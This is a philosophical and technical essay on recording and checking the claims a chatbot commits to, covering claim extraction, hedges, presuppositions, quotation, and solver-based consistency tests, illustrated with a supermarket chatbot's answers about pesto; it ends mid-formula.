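An evaluator should choose the bearer of a commitment to suit the purpose of the test. For testing whether a chatbot contradicts its earlier answers, the right bearer is the conversation. A regulator worried about customers should choose the company, because customers rely on the company rather than on a single conversation. A developer comparing two versions of a model can choose the weights, keep the instruction and the sampling settings fixed, and report how often each answer appears. The evaluator should choose before reading the transcripts. Otherwise a developer could hide contradictions between chats by treating each chat as a separate bearer, or a critic could count thousands of them by attributing every chat to the weights.

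The stipulation also determines how much a retraction withdraws. If Anna returns to her chat and Max corrects the answer, the correction removes "no nuts" from the record of that conversation. But "no nuts" stays on the supermarket's record for any other customers who received the same answer, until the supermarket tells them about the correction.

Stipulating a bearer can't show that the bearer undertook anything or believes what is on its record. Fenoglio could accept the whole procedure as a way for people to keep score on outputs, and Williams and Bayne could accept it while regarding Max as a proto-asserter. The stipulation also doesn't decide who must compensate Anna's guest. If the evaluator's report names "the model" as the bearer, the supermarket can't use that as a defence, just as Air Canada couldn't avoid liability by blaming its chatbot.

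## From text to claims: what was asserted, implied or only quoted

Before a scorekeeper can record anything, somebody has to turn the text into a list of claims. Some philosophers think a language model's output contains none. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

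Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to determine what she said, even when her hearers take her to mean something else. They extend this to all words, because the same sounds and marks could belong to endlessly many languages. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, while in Britain it can also mean the back of a car, and Sita's intention determines which English she is speaking. The intention needn't be conscious, as long as a thought about the animal bat led her to say the sentence.

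Their second premise rests on how models process text. Software breaks the text into tokens, which often don't match units of meaning. Each token gets the same numerical code in every context, so "bat" has the same code in a sentence about caves as in one about cricket. Training then rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens follow which. But the point about codes holds only at the input. Each layer of a transformer mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so the internal representation of "bat" soon differs between the two sentences. This removes one reason for thinking that nothing inside the model could distinguish the two senses, though it doesn't show that the model intends anything.

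Mandelkern and Linzen reject the first premise in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). They argue that a name refers to someone because of its history of use in a community. Suppose a student's only belief about the mathematician Peano is a false one from a bad website. She is still talking about Peano when she repeats it, and a model trained on text in which people used his name can also refer to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Saul Kripke's point that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. For example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor.

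Another reply is that accepting the argument would undermine public checking of outputs, which requires us to tell true sentences from false ones. Baggio and Murphy point out in *On the referential capacity of language models* that we couldn't do this for a model's biography of Peano if "Peano" in it referred to nobody. They themselves deny that models' words refer, and hold that readers supply the interpretation, so this is a problem for the meaninglessness view but doesn't refute it.

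Leighton's reply in *Do LLMs Speak?* is the most useful for a scorekeeper: we can study what a model's output entitles readers to infer, and how the model responds to correction, before theorists agree about meaning. When a model outputs "The capital of France is Paris", readers are entitled to infer that Paris is in France but not that Lyon is the capital, and the model usually adjusts its answer when somebody corrects it. Leighton credits models with responding to norms but not with owning them, which would mean treating their claims as commitments they can be held accountable for. Poibeau adds in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model's words could refer successfully while its statements were still false or unstable, so a theory of reference would leave the question of factuality largely open.

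Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that readers give outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, and that people learn true things this way. If somebody asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot replies that bats can, the reader takes "bats" to mean the animals, because an answer about sports equipment would be irrelevant and false. A scorekeeper can work with ersatz meanings, but needs another rule when a sentence is ambiguous and the context doesn't help. On their view, there is then no fact about what the model meant, as there would be about what Sita meant.

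### Splitting the text

FActScore, from 2023, made it common to split a long answer into small facts and check each one. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a Microsoft Research system that does this splitting in three stages. For each sentence, a language model first removes whatever nobody could verify, then resolves ambiguities, and finally divides the sentence into claims that make sense alone. It resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the interpretation, given the question and the context. This test makes no reference to the speaker's intentions. If readers wouldn't agree, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

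Suppose that on 3 June 2026 Anna asks Max, the supermarket's chatbot, whether the shop's green pesto is safe for her guest, and gets a longer answer than before:

> Our supplier changed the green pesto's recipe again in March, and it probably contains no cashews now. Some of the jars on our shelves are from the new batch. One customer review says the pesto is full of cashews. If your guest has eaten from an old jar, call a doctor.

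The first sentence contains two claims, one about the recipe and one about cashews, and an extractor can split it at "and". But it is hard to decide when to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. An extractor could split this into one claim for each state, but it could also go on to extract "California exists". An evaluator who reports contradictions as a share of all claims could halve the rate by splitting twice as finely, so the level of detail has to stay the same for all the models being compared.

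An extractor can also stop too early. The one in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists at most four claims per sentence and ten in total. Those limits are high enough for Max's four sentences, but the extractor might omit claims near the end of a long answer.

### Restoring the context

"It probably contains no cashews now" is useless on its own, because a later reader won't know what "it" is or when "now" was. The extractor should write something like "The supermarket's own green pesto probably contained no cashews on 3 June 2026."

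A check for missing context can fail if it treats a list of claims as a whole. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a system that splits a sentence about Albert Einstein publishing special relativity in 1905 and receiving the Nobel Prize in 1921. The second claim comes out as "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." Checking that every name in the original appears somewhere in the list doesn't reveal the problem, because Einstein's name is in the first claim. The software has to check each claim separately to detect the pronoun, which it then replaces with his name.

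An extracted claim can lack necessary context even when it has no unclear pronouns. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only that he supports government regulations, a fact-checker may find him opposing rules for AI and mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether adding the context would change the fact-checker's verdict, instead of asking people whether a claim looks complete.

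When the extractor adds context, it may fill a gap wrongly. If it replaced "now" with "since March", it would attribute to Max a claim about every jar made in the spring. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) addresses this by keeping an exact quotation next to each rewritten claim. Ordinary software then finds the quotation in the source, so a reader can compare the two. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes that splitting and restoring context work against each other, because each split removes context that somebody then has to put back.

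An extractor may even correct the text without flagging the change. If Max had written that the new recipe was "nut-free, with almonds instead of cashews", a language model extracting the claims might drop "nut-free" while tidying the sentence, and the scorekeeper would not see the contradiction. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment* therefore tells the extractor to copy each claim as written, even if it is implausible or contradictory. This instruction conflicts with rewriting claims to stand alone, which is another reason to keep the quotation and the rewritten version side by side.

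### Keeping "probably" and "some"

A hedge is part of what a speaker claims. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) uses a scoring rule in which words such as "likely" and "often" determine what has to be shown, and exceptions don't count against a claim that allowed for them. If the extractor drops "probably", Max is recorded as saying that the pesto contains no cashews, and a single jar with cashews makes that false. Max's actual claim was weaker and could have been reasonable given the information available. Dropping "some" is more dangerous, because Anna would take "The jars on our shelves are from the new batch" to mean that she could pick up any jar.

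*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that language models systematically distort how certain a text sounds when they rewrite it, and most of those tested tend to make it more certain. For example, Qwen3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, turned a tentative reading of a scan into a definite finding. In scientific text, most of the change came in the first rewrite, but in medical text it grew with repeated rewriting. Extracting claims is a form of rewriting, so each extra step could remove a qualifier such as "probably". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports a similar loss when software condenses text into a stored memory, and found it with more than one extraction model. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's theory to explain the harm. Asserting a claim licenses readers to use it as a premise, so if the claim is overstated, the conclusions they draw from it also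 lack support.

Some evaluators remove hedges deliberately. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses one prompt to strip hedges from two answers before checking whether they contradict each other, and another to score how decisive an answer is. Measuring contradiction and decisiveness separately makes sense for studying how models express uncertainty, but stripping hedges from a commitment record would create false contradictions. "The pesto may contain cashews" and "The pesto may contain no cashews" are compatible, but they contradict each other once "may" is removed. The first prompt also lists "It is impossible" as a hedge to ignore. Applied literally, that instruction would turn "It is impossible that the pesto contains cashews" into "The pesto contains cashews".

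### What the text takes for granted or suggests

Max's first sentence also commits it to a claim it doesn't state, that the supplier had changed the recipe before. The word "again" makes this a presupposition, which is information that a speaker treats as already accepted. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of political questions with false presuppositions, lists "again" in its annotation guidelines among the expressions that produce presuppositions, together with verbs such as "regret" and "find out". Presuppositions remain when we turn a sentence into a question. "Did the supplier change the recipe again in March?" doesn't claim that a change took place in March, but it still presupposes an earlier one. An extractor that lists only what Max states will miss the earlier change, and Anna may never think to ask about it.

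Looking for presuppositions produces false positives. One prompt in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) asks a model for the explicit and implicit assumptions in a statement, and says there will always be at least one. This reduces the risk of missing an assumption, but it could lead the model to invent one. The paper's main finding is that poor checking of presuppositions makes a system worse at answering questions in general. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) instead breaks a claim into questions meant to contain no presuppositions. For Max, these might be whether the supplier changed the recipe in March and whether it had changed the recipe before. The method improved claim verification, although the researchers didn't check by hand that the questions were free of presuppositions.

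"Some of the jars on our shelves are from the new batch" suggests that others aren't. This is an implicature, something a speaker conveys without the words stating it or strictly committing the speaker to it. Max could add "in fact, all of them are" without contradicting itself, but it couldn't add that the recipe had never changed before March. A scorekeeper should therefore mark implicatures as such and delete any that the speaker cancels.

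Implied claims still belong on the record, because a literally true answer can mislead. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about John and Marilyn's fight and break-up, which fits the facts but is misleading if John had already decided to leave before the fight. The paper counts as implied whatever human readers would typically infer or accept. On Grice's theory, an implicature depends partly on what the speaker intends, but this standard depends only on readers, so it can apply to Max. It is also vague, so a hostile evaluator could fill the record with claims that Max never suggested. Having several people list the implications independently, and keeping only those most of them found, would limit this.

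### Quotation counted as assertion

When Max reports that a customer wrote in a review that the pesto is full of cashews, Max is committed only to the customer having written this, not to its being true. An extractor that attributes the customer's claim to Max would wrongly record Max as contradicting its own first sentence.

This mistake produced a false result in research on teams of AI agents. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdraws an earlier conclusion that letting agents read each other's output spread false claims between them. In the experiment, three agents planned a trip, and one of them had instructions to use the wrong destination. A language model judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts as a hallucination. If a planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task said Barcelona, the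 judge could count that statement too, although the planner had only reported its teammate's error.

Rodrigues then had three other models label 1,832 saved outputs from a later version of the experiment. For each of six facts, they marked whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed one to somebody else, asserted the right value or didn't mention the fact. The rate of mentioned errors is the sum of the first two:

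mentioned = asserted + attributed

| Average share of the six facts per output | Agents exchange no messages | Every agent reads every output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Wrong value only attributed | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong value mentioned | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |

Among agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, sharing outputs greatly increased the number of reported errors, but there was no detectable change in how often agents asserted them. Of the 50 outputs in which the other two agents had seen the wrong destination, 49 only attributed it to another source and one gave the correct destination. But with agents running on a Llama model, 2 of 40 such outputs adopted the wrong destination, and in later trials asserted errors increased slightly when a label from either of two judges was enough to count an error as asserted.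 The three judges mostly agreed, but people haven't yet checked their labels, so the judges could share a mistake.

*Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) measured the same ability on news text in which people had marked who presents what as fact. Its example is "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer is committed to the company having said this, but only the company is committed to the phasing out. The best F1 score was 78.9% on the writer's commitments and 25.3%, from a different model, on those of quoted sources. F1 combines precision (the share of a system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). A system had to get the source, the event and the label all exactly right, so the second score doesn't mean that models misread three quotations out of four. Still, the most common error, with 123 cases, was naming the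 wrong source, often the writer. The systems used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

Quotation is only one way to include a sentence without asserting it. Max's last sentence raises only the possibility that Anna's guest has eaten from an old jar, but an extractor that splits the sentence at the comma might list this as a fact. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating everything in a text as verifiable can cause examples and hypotheticals to be counted as claims, and unfairly penalise the model that wrote them. "Call a doctor" is advice, so Claimify would probably remove it in its first stage, and a record of factual claims can leave it out too.

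With the context restored and the force marked, Max's paragraph gives these entries:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The supplier changed the green pesto's recipe in March 2026 | Assertion |
| The supplier had changed the recipe before | Presupposition of "again" |
| The pesto probably contained no cashews on 3 June 2026 | Assertion, hedge included |
| Some of the pesto jars on the shelves that day were from the new batch | Assertion |
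| Other jars on the shelves were not | Implicature of "some", which Max can cancel |
| A customer review calls the pesto full of cashews | Assertion |
| The pesto is full of cashews | The reviewer's claim, not Max's |
| Anna's guest has eaten from an old jar | Supposition, not a commitment |

### How accurate automatic extraction is

Automatic extractors rarely invent claims, but they often omit them or leave them unclear. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other systems on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, using OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout:

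| System | Claims extracted | Share that follow from the source | Share of verifiable details captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore scores highest for faithfulness but misses nearly half of the details. DnD captures the most details, but about one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the text. Claimify was right 91.8% of the time about whether a sentence contained a factual claim, and 87.9% of the time about which details to include or leave out. About 80% of its claims passed a test of whether missing context would change a fact-checker's verdict. A language model did most of this scoring. When the researchers labelled 80 claims themselves, they disagreed with the model about whether the claim followed from the source in five cases. They didn't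 score presuppositions or implicatures separately.

The accuracy of claim extraction also depends on the text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 model answers by hand. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 (3.2%) didn't make sense alone. Peer reviews of scientific papers are much harder, perhaps because reviewers often refer to "the method" or "Figure 1". In *Peerify* (2026), three extractors had a precision of 0.87 to 0.89 on such reviews but a recall of only 0.54 to 0.76, and between a third and just over half of their claims made sense alone. When recall is low, a count of contradictions is probably too low, and a count of zero may only mean that the extractor missed one of two conflicting claims.

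### Can a speaker without beliefs assert anything?

The entries marked "assertion" face one more objection. Philosophers often hold that asserting something represents the speaker as believing it. This is the usual explanation of Moore's paradox, the puzzle of why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd. Suppose that Max, when Anna asks, tells her that it is a program and has no beliefs. Each of its answers about the shop's products then seems to amount to "This is so, but I don't believe it," which means that either all its answers are absurd or they aren't assertions.

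In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how 12 language models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight ones, handle such sentences. They used 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed." A character called Robin sincerely says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and the model has to decide whether this makes sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences generally didn't make the models accept them more often.

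The researchers then kept the same wording but had the speaker read the first half aloud instead of asserting it. Robin's teacher asks her to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, so she reads out "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. The classroom setting alone explains little of this, since it raised acceptance of coherent sentences by only 6 and 15 points respectively. For "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where Robin isn't reading the first half, the changes were −4 and 10 points. The models were responding to the difference between reading a sentence and asserting it, and a scorekeeper needs a program that marks force to make that distinction.

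They may not be doing so by working out what Robin would say, however. The researchers asked each model, as a speaker, how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each of 12 situations. They also asked it, as a listener, which situations Robin was likely to be in when she said each sentence. If a listener reasons about the speaker, the answers should fit this rule:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

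The left side is the listener's judgment, and the last term is the speaker's. If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, the last term is zero, so a listener who hears the sentence should rule that situation out, however common it is. The models often failed to do this. In one situation, Robin's evidence shows that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe that it isn't. For example, she might read a glass walkway's inspection report and still expect the floor to give way. As speakers, most of the models ruled out the Moorean sentence here and had Robin deny the claim instead. As listeners, many of the same models allowed this situation as a possible source of the Moorean sentence. Models allowed between 2% and 34% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family, and between 27% and 58% when they reasoned first.

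When the sentence appeared without context, the models rejected it in 70% of the reasoning traces by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. They caution that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and that larger commercial models might behave differently. If their conclusion is right, a model that marks force well in textbook cases could still fail on unfamiliar ones.

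None of this shows that Max can't assert. The objection treats a norm of assertion as a condition for asserting at all. If the norm is to assert only what one believes, a speaker without beliefs breaks it with every assertion, but liars break it too, and they still make assertions. Some philosophers instead hold that one should assert only what one has good grounds for. On that norm, the person on the walkway may say that it is safe although she doesn't believe it, and Max may report what is on an ingredient list whether or not it believes anything. When the models in the study played the speaker, most of them followed the belief norm. That shows how they expect Robin to talk, but it doesn't establish which norm applies to Max. The objection would exclude Max only with the further premise that only believers can assert, which doesn't follow from Moore's paradox.

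The comparison with Robin is also loose. "I don't believe that" usually expresses doubt about the claim in question, whereas a chatbot's general statement that it has no beliefs expresses no doubt about the pesto and gives Anna no reason to think that the pesto contains cashews. A scorekeeper can record the disclaimer as one more claim, about Max, which is compatible with everything Max has said about the pesto and withdraws none of it.

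A disclaimer about the act itself would change what Max is committed to. If Max had said that it was only reading out the supplier's leaflet, it would be in the same position as Robin with the worksheet. The scorekeeper would assign the claim about cashews to the supplier, and Max would be committed only to having read the leaflet correctly.

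## What follows logically from what was said

A list of claims records what Max has asserted. It doesn't yet show what else has to be true if those claims are. Suppose Anna asks about one particular jar of pesto, with a blue lid, and gets three answers in the course of a chat:

1. No jar from the new batch contains cashews.
2. The jar with the blue lid is from the new batch.
3. The jar with the blue lid contains cashews.

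Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. There are four possibilities for the blue-lidded jar (assume that no other jar makes answer 1 false):

| The jar with the blue lid | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New batch, cashews | False | True | True |
| New batch, no cashews | True | True | False |
| Old batch, cashews | True | False | True |
| Old batch, no cashews | True | False | False |

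A set of claims is satisfiable if they are all true in at least one possible situation. Each pair of answers is true together in some row, but no row has all three true. A claim follows logically from a set if it is true in every situation where the whole set is true. Answers 1 and 2 are both true only in the second row, so it follows from them that the jar contains no cashews. The closure of a set is the set together with everything that follows from it.

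A claim follows from a set of claims exactly when adding the claim's negation makes the set unsatisfiable. A solver, a program that tests satisfiability, can therefore also test whether a claim follows from a set.

An evaluator who compares answers two at a time will miss contradictions like the one Anna got. The test of moral consistency in *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) has this weakness. A model answers three questions about each scenario, and human annotators and agents running on Google's Gemini translate each answer into statements of logic. The analysis then compares the three sets of statements in pairs, so it would miss a conflict that appears only when all three are combined.

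### Assertions, denials and the inferences people accept

Speakers deny claims as well as asserting them, and a record that lists only assertions leaves out part of what they can be held to. Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, follows the logician Greg Restall in writing a position as [C : D], where C is the set of claims a speaker asserts and D the set the speaker denies. A position is incoherent if the speaker can't uphold all of it together. This can happen in three ways:

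- Two assertions clash, as when Max asserts both that the pesto is nut-free and that it contains cashews.
- Two denials clash. If every jar is from the old batch or the new one, Max can't deny both that the blue-lidded jar is old and that it is new.
- An assertion clashes with a denial. Max can't assert that the pesto contains cashews and deny that it contains nuts.

The third case gives another definition of consequence: B follows from A if the position [A : B] is incoherent, meaning that a speaker can't coherently assert A and deny B. The earlier definition used situations and truth instead. The new one also covers material inferences, such as the one from cashews to nuts, which no solver could find from the form of the sentences.

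Someone still has to specify which material inferences are good. Allen's system, Elenchus, gets them from a dialogue between a human expert, who is the respondent, and a language model, which is the opponent. The dialogue is modelled on the medieval obligationes, but the expert, unlike Burley's respondent, chooses the starting claims. The model flags parts of the expert's position as incoherent. The expert must deal with each of these "tensions" by retracting a claim, refining it or contesting the tension.

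Suppose the supermarket's buyer asserts that the pesto contains cashews and denies that it contains nuts. The model flags a tension. If the buyer withdraws the denial, she treats the two as incompatible and so endorses the inference from cashews to nuts, which Elenchus records. A botanist might contest the tension instead, and Elenchus would then record no inference. Nobody has to write a dictionary beforehand, because the inferences come from what the respondent withdraws under questioning.

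Allen tried the system on 350 words of PROV-O, a web standard for describing where data came from, with an expert respondent who had co-edited the family of standards it belongs to. The model extracted ten commitments from the text and raised seven challenges. By the end, the expert had 19 commitments and no denials, and had accepted nine inferences and retracted one claim. Six of the seven challenges matched disputes in the standard's working group, according to a later history based on 8,820 emails and 152 teleconferences. This shows that the model can raise sensible challenges but not, as Allen acknowledges, that it can find tensions the expert had missed.

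Allen also interprets gaps in the record. The record has inferences from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C. Another inference holds until somebody adds a premise. Allen matches these gaps to deliberate design choices in the standard. But Elenchus records only the exact inferences the expert accepted, plus the rule that nobody may assert and deny the same claim. The inference from A to C is missing because nobody accepted it as a separate step, and adding any premise to an accepted inference produces one that isn't on the list. The gaps may match the design choices, but the expert didn't create them by rejecting anything.

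An evaluator of chatbots would need to reverse the roles and make the chatbot the respondent. Elenchus relies on the expert to reject spurious tensions, but a chatbot that concedes whenever someone objects would endorse almost any inference put to it. The evaluator could test for this by including some plainly spurious tensions and counting how many the chatbot accepts.

### Checking answers with a solver

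Where the inferences are strictly logical, a solver can do the checking. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, built a method around one. A model reads a case file, which is a set of premises P such as the rules for booking a meeting room, and then answers several related questions about it. For each statement in question, it answers that the premises entail it, that they contradict it or that its truth is unknown. The record after t answers is

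Bₜ = φ(P) ∧ ψ(q₁, a₁) ∧ ψ(q₂, a₂) ∧ … ∧ ψ(qₜ, aₜ)

Here ∧ means "and", φ(P) is the case file translated into logic, and ψ(q, a) is the commitment from giving answer a to question q. An answer of "entailed" adds the statement to the record, "contradicted" adds its negation, and "unknown" adds nothing. The answers are consistent up to t if Bₜ is satisfiable.

Take a case file with one premise, that no jar from the new batch contains cashews. Let N mean that the blue-lidded jar is from the new batch and C that it contains cashews, so the premise implies N → ¬C (if N, then not C). The method then works as follows:

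1. Extraction. The model answers that N is entailed. A further prompt asks it to state the commitment in logical notation, and N goes on the record.
2. Solver check. The solver tests (N → ¬C) ∧ N and finds it satisfiable. When the model later answers that C is entailed too, the solver tests (N → ¬C) ∧ N ∧ C and finds that it isn't.
3. Finding the conflict. The solver returns a set of commitments that already clash with one another or with the case file, here N and C. With a long record, this saves searching through dozens of innocent entries. The set should be small, but nothing guarantees that it is the smallest possible.
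4. Repair. The model sees the conflicting commitments and proposes a change. It can change its latest answer, weaken the commitment drawn from it, or withdraw earlier ones. The solver accepts a proposal only if the result is satisfiable. Among acceptable proposals, the method prefers the one that withdraws the fewest earlier commitments, a preference borrowed from belief revision theory. After two failed attempts, it drops the latest commitment and records "unknown".

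In the example, changing the answer about C to "unknown" restores consistency. But the premise doesn't settle N either, so the answer about N should also have been "unknown", and the record still contains that error. The repair kept the answer about N only because that question came first, so the order of the questions affects the result, as in Burley's game.

Salla and colleagues wrote 390 case files: 120 about relations between things, 100 about times and capacities, 80 about policies and rules, and 90 that deliberately leave something open. There are 2,450 sets of about five questions each. Three annotators labelled every case file and agreed well (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Salla and colleagues contradict themselves about how the labels were checked. They write in one place that a solver verified every label, and in another that it checked 50 case files and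 that they relied on the annotators for the other 340.

The experiments covered eight models with downloadable weights, five of which were tested with every method: DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B. The main measure is the share of question sets whose final record is satisfiable.

| Method | Correct answers, five-model average | Consistent sets, DeepSeek-R1 | Consistent sets, five-model average | Time compared with direct answers |
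|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 77% | 56% | 52% | 1.0 |
| Written reasoning first | 81% | 60% | 56% | 1.2 |
| Majority vote of 20 attempts | 83% | 63% | 59% | 2.7 |
| Solver check | 79% | 88% | 84% | 1.3 |
| Solver check and repair | 82% | 94% | 91% | 1.5 |

The rise from 0.56 to 0.94 that Salla and colleagues report in their summary is for DeepSeek-R1, the best of the five models. Some improvement was inevitable because the method removes the fault that the measure counts. The comparison with voting is more informative. Voting gave the most correct answers but left about four in ten sets contradictory, since each vote covers only one question. The models answered "unknown" between 17% and 19% of the time across the settings, so the solver method didn't gain consistency by avoiding answers. The remaining failures came from extraction errors, solver timeouts and sets that would have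 needed more than three retractions.

However, some of the "cross-query contradictions" in these figures may be ordinary errors about the case file. The case file is part of the record from the start, so if the premises entail a statement and the model answers "contradicted", that single mistake makes the set unsatisfiable. An evaluator could separate these errors from self-contradictions by running the solver again without φ(P), though this would miss answers that conflict only because of a premise. Extraction also introduces errors. In a hand-checked sample of 100 cases, about 93% of the extracted commitments matched the model's answers.

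Salla and colleagues call Bₜ a "belief state", but their method does not require one. The solver compares the commitments in the answers with the premises in the case file. It could check the answers of a medieval respondent defending a false positum in the same way. The paper also calls the entries in Bₜ "commitments", and Bₜ as a whole could be called a "commitment record" without any change to the method.

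### Asking about a statement and its negation

A simpler test, which needs no case file and sometimes no solver, is to ask the model about a statement and then, in a fresh chat, about its negation or an equivalent sentence. Because the questions come in separate chats, the evaluator should record any inconsistency between the answers under the model's weights rather than under either conversation.

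Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions and four variants of each for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. In one question, the premises are that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, and the model must say whether the ground is wet. One variant replaces the first premise with its contrapositive (if the ground is not wet, it is not raining). Another puts the question as a double negative (is it not the case that the ground is not wet?), a third negates it (is the ground not wet?), and the fourth uses the passive voice. The model passes only if it answers the original and all four variants correctly.

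| Model, tested in April 2026 | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini almost never got the original question wrong, but it failed two in five question families. It scored 98.7% on passive versions and only 72.4% on contrapositives, so the difficulty was with the logic rather than with rewording itself. Asking each question only once would have missed nearly all of these failures.

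Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on nested negations from 50% to 94% of families but lowered its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. Gu and Chen traced the drop to 119 answers of "Cannot be determined", all of them wrong. Whether these answers count as contradictions depends on how they are recorded. Salla and colleagues' method treats "cannot be determined" as withholding an answer, so it adds nothing to the record and contradicts nothing. If it instead counts as a claim that the premises leave the matter open, it contradicts a "yes" to an equivalent question. Both methods are defensible, but the first would make GPT-5.4 with reasoning look far more consistent than it does in the table.

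Language models often answer "unknown" when the premises settle the question. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, gave two models 204 problems written as logical formulas, under a strict prompt that allowed no written reasoning. Where the premises settled the answer, GPT-5.2 replied "unknown" 41.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 72.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues then asked about each statement and its negation, and used a definite answer to one to fill in the other. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude. The method took between four and five calls per problem, and it increased the number of open questions that Claude wrongly answered "true" or "false" from 13 to 21.

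A model will seldom contradict itself if it rarely commits to an answer. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, found an extreme case among small models. They asked each model whether the premises entail a statement and whether they entail its negation, and counted a violation when the two probabilities of "yes" added up to more than 1. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest average violation, 0.025, but gave a definite verdict on only 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama gave a definite verdict on 79.4% and violated the rule every time.

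Mohammad and Hasan describe this as a trade-off between coherence and commitment. The trade-off is partly arithmetic, because a total below 1 can't produce a violation. But a model that answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other has a total of exactly 1, so a model can be both fully committed and coherent. A contradiction rate still means little without the share of questions that the model answered.

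The wording of the negated question can also affect the answer. "Is it not correct that the pesto is nut-free?" invites agreement, so a model that tends to agree may output "yes" to both that question and the plain one. For this reason, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also uses the more neutral pair "Is it true that" and "Is it false that".

How well language models handle negation varies a good deal with the task, so a single figure for it would be misleading. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models had to give a different answer when the prompt was negated, and did so only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time. But in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3-32B whether people and language models are conscious, and a high probability of "yes" to a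 statement usually went with a low one for its negation.

### Proofs that their own authors reject

Longer arguments give a model more chances to contradict itself. In Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, models wrote proofs for 300 logic problems. Each step stated that one formula followed from at most five others, and a solver checked it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou introduced the limit of five after some OpenAI models submitted one-line proofs that derived the conclusion from all the premises at once.

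One study had nine leading models write proofs, then showed each model steps from its own proofs, one at a time, and asked whether each step followed. A model that writes a step is committed to the inference in it, so if it rejects the inference when asked, its two outputs conflict. All nine models wrote proofs with invalid steps that they rejected when shown them separately.

The scale of the problem is easy to misread. Arkoudas and Batzoglou turn the share x of conflicting proofs into a stability index:

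index = 1 − log(1 + 5x) / log 6

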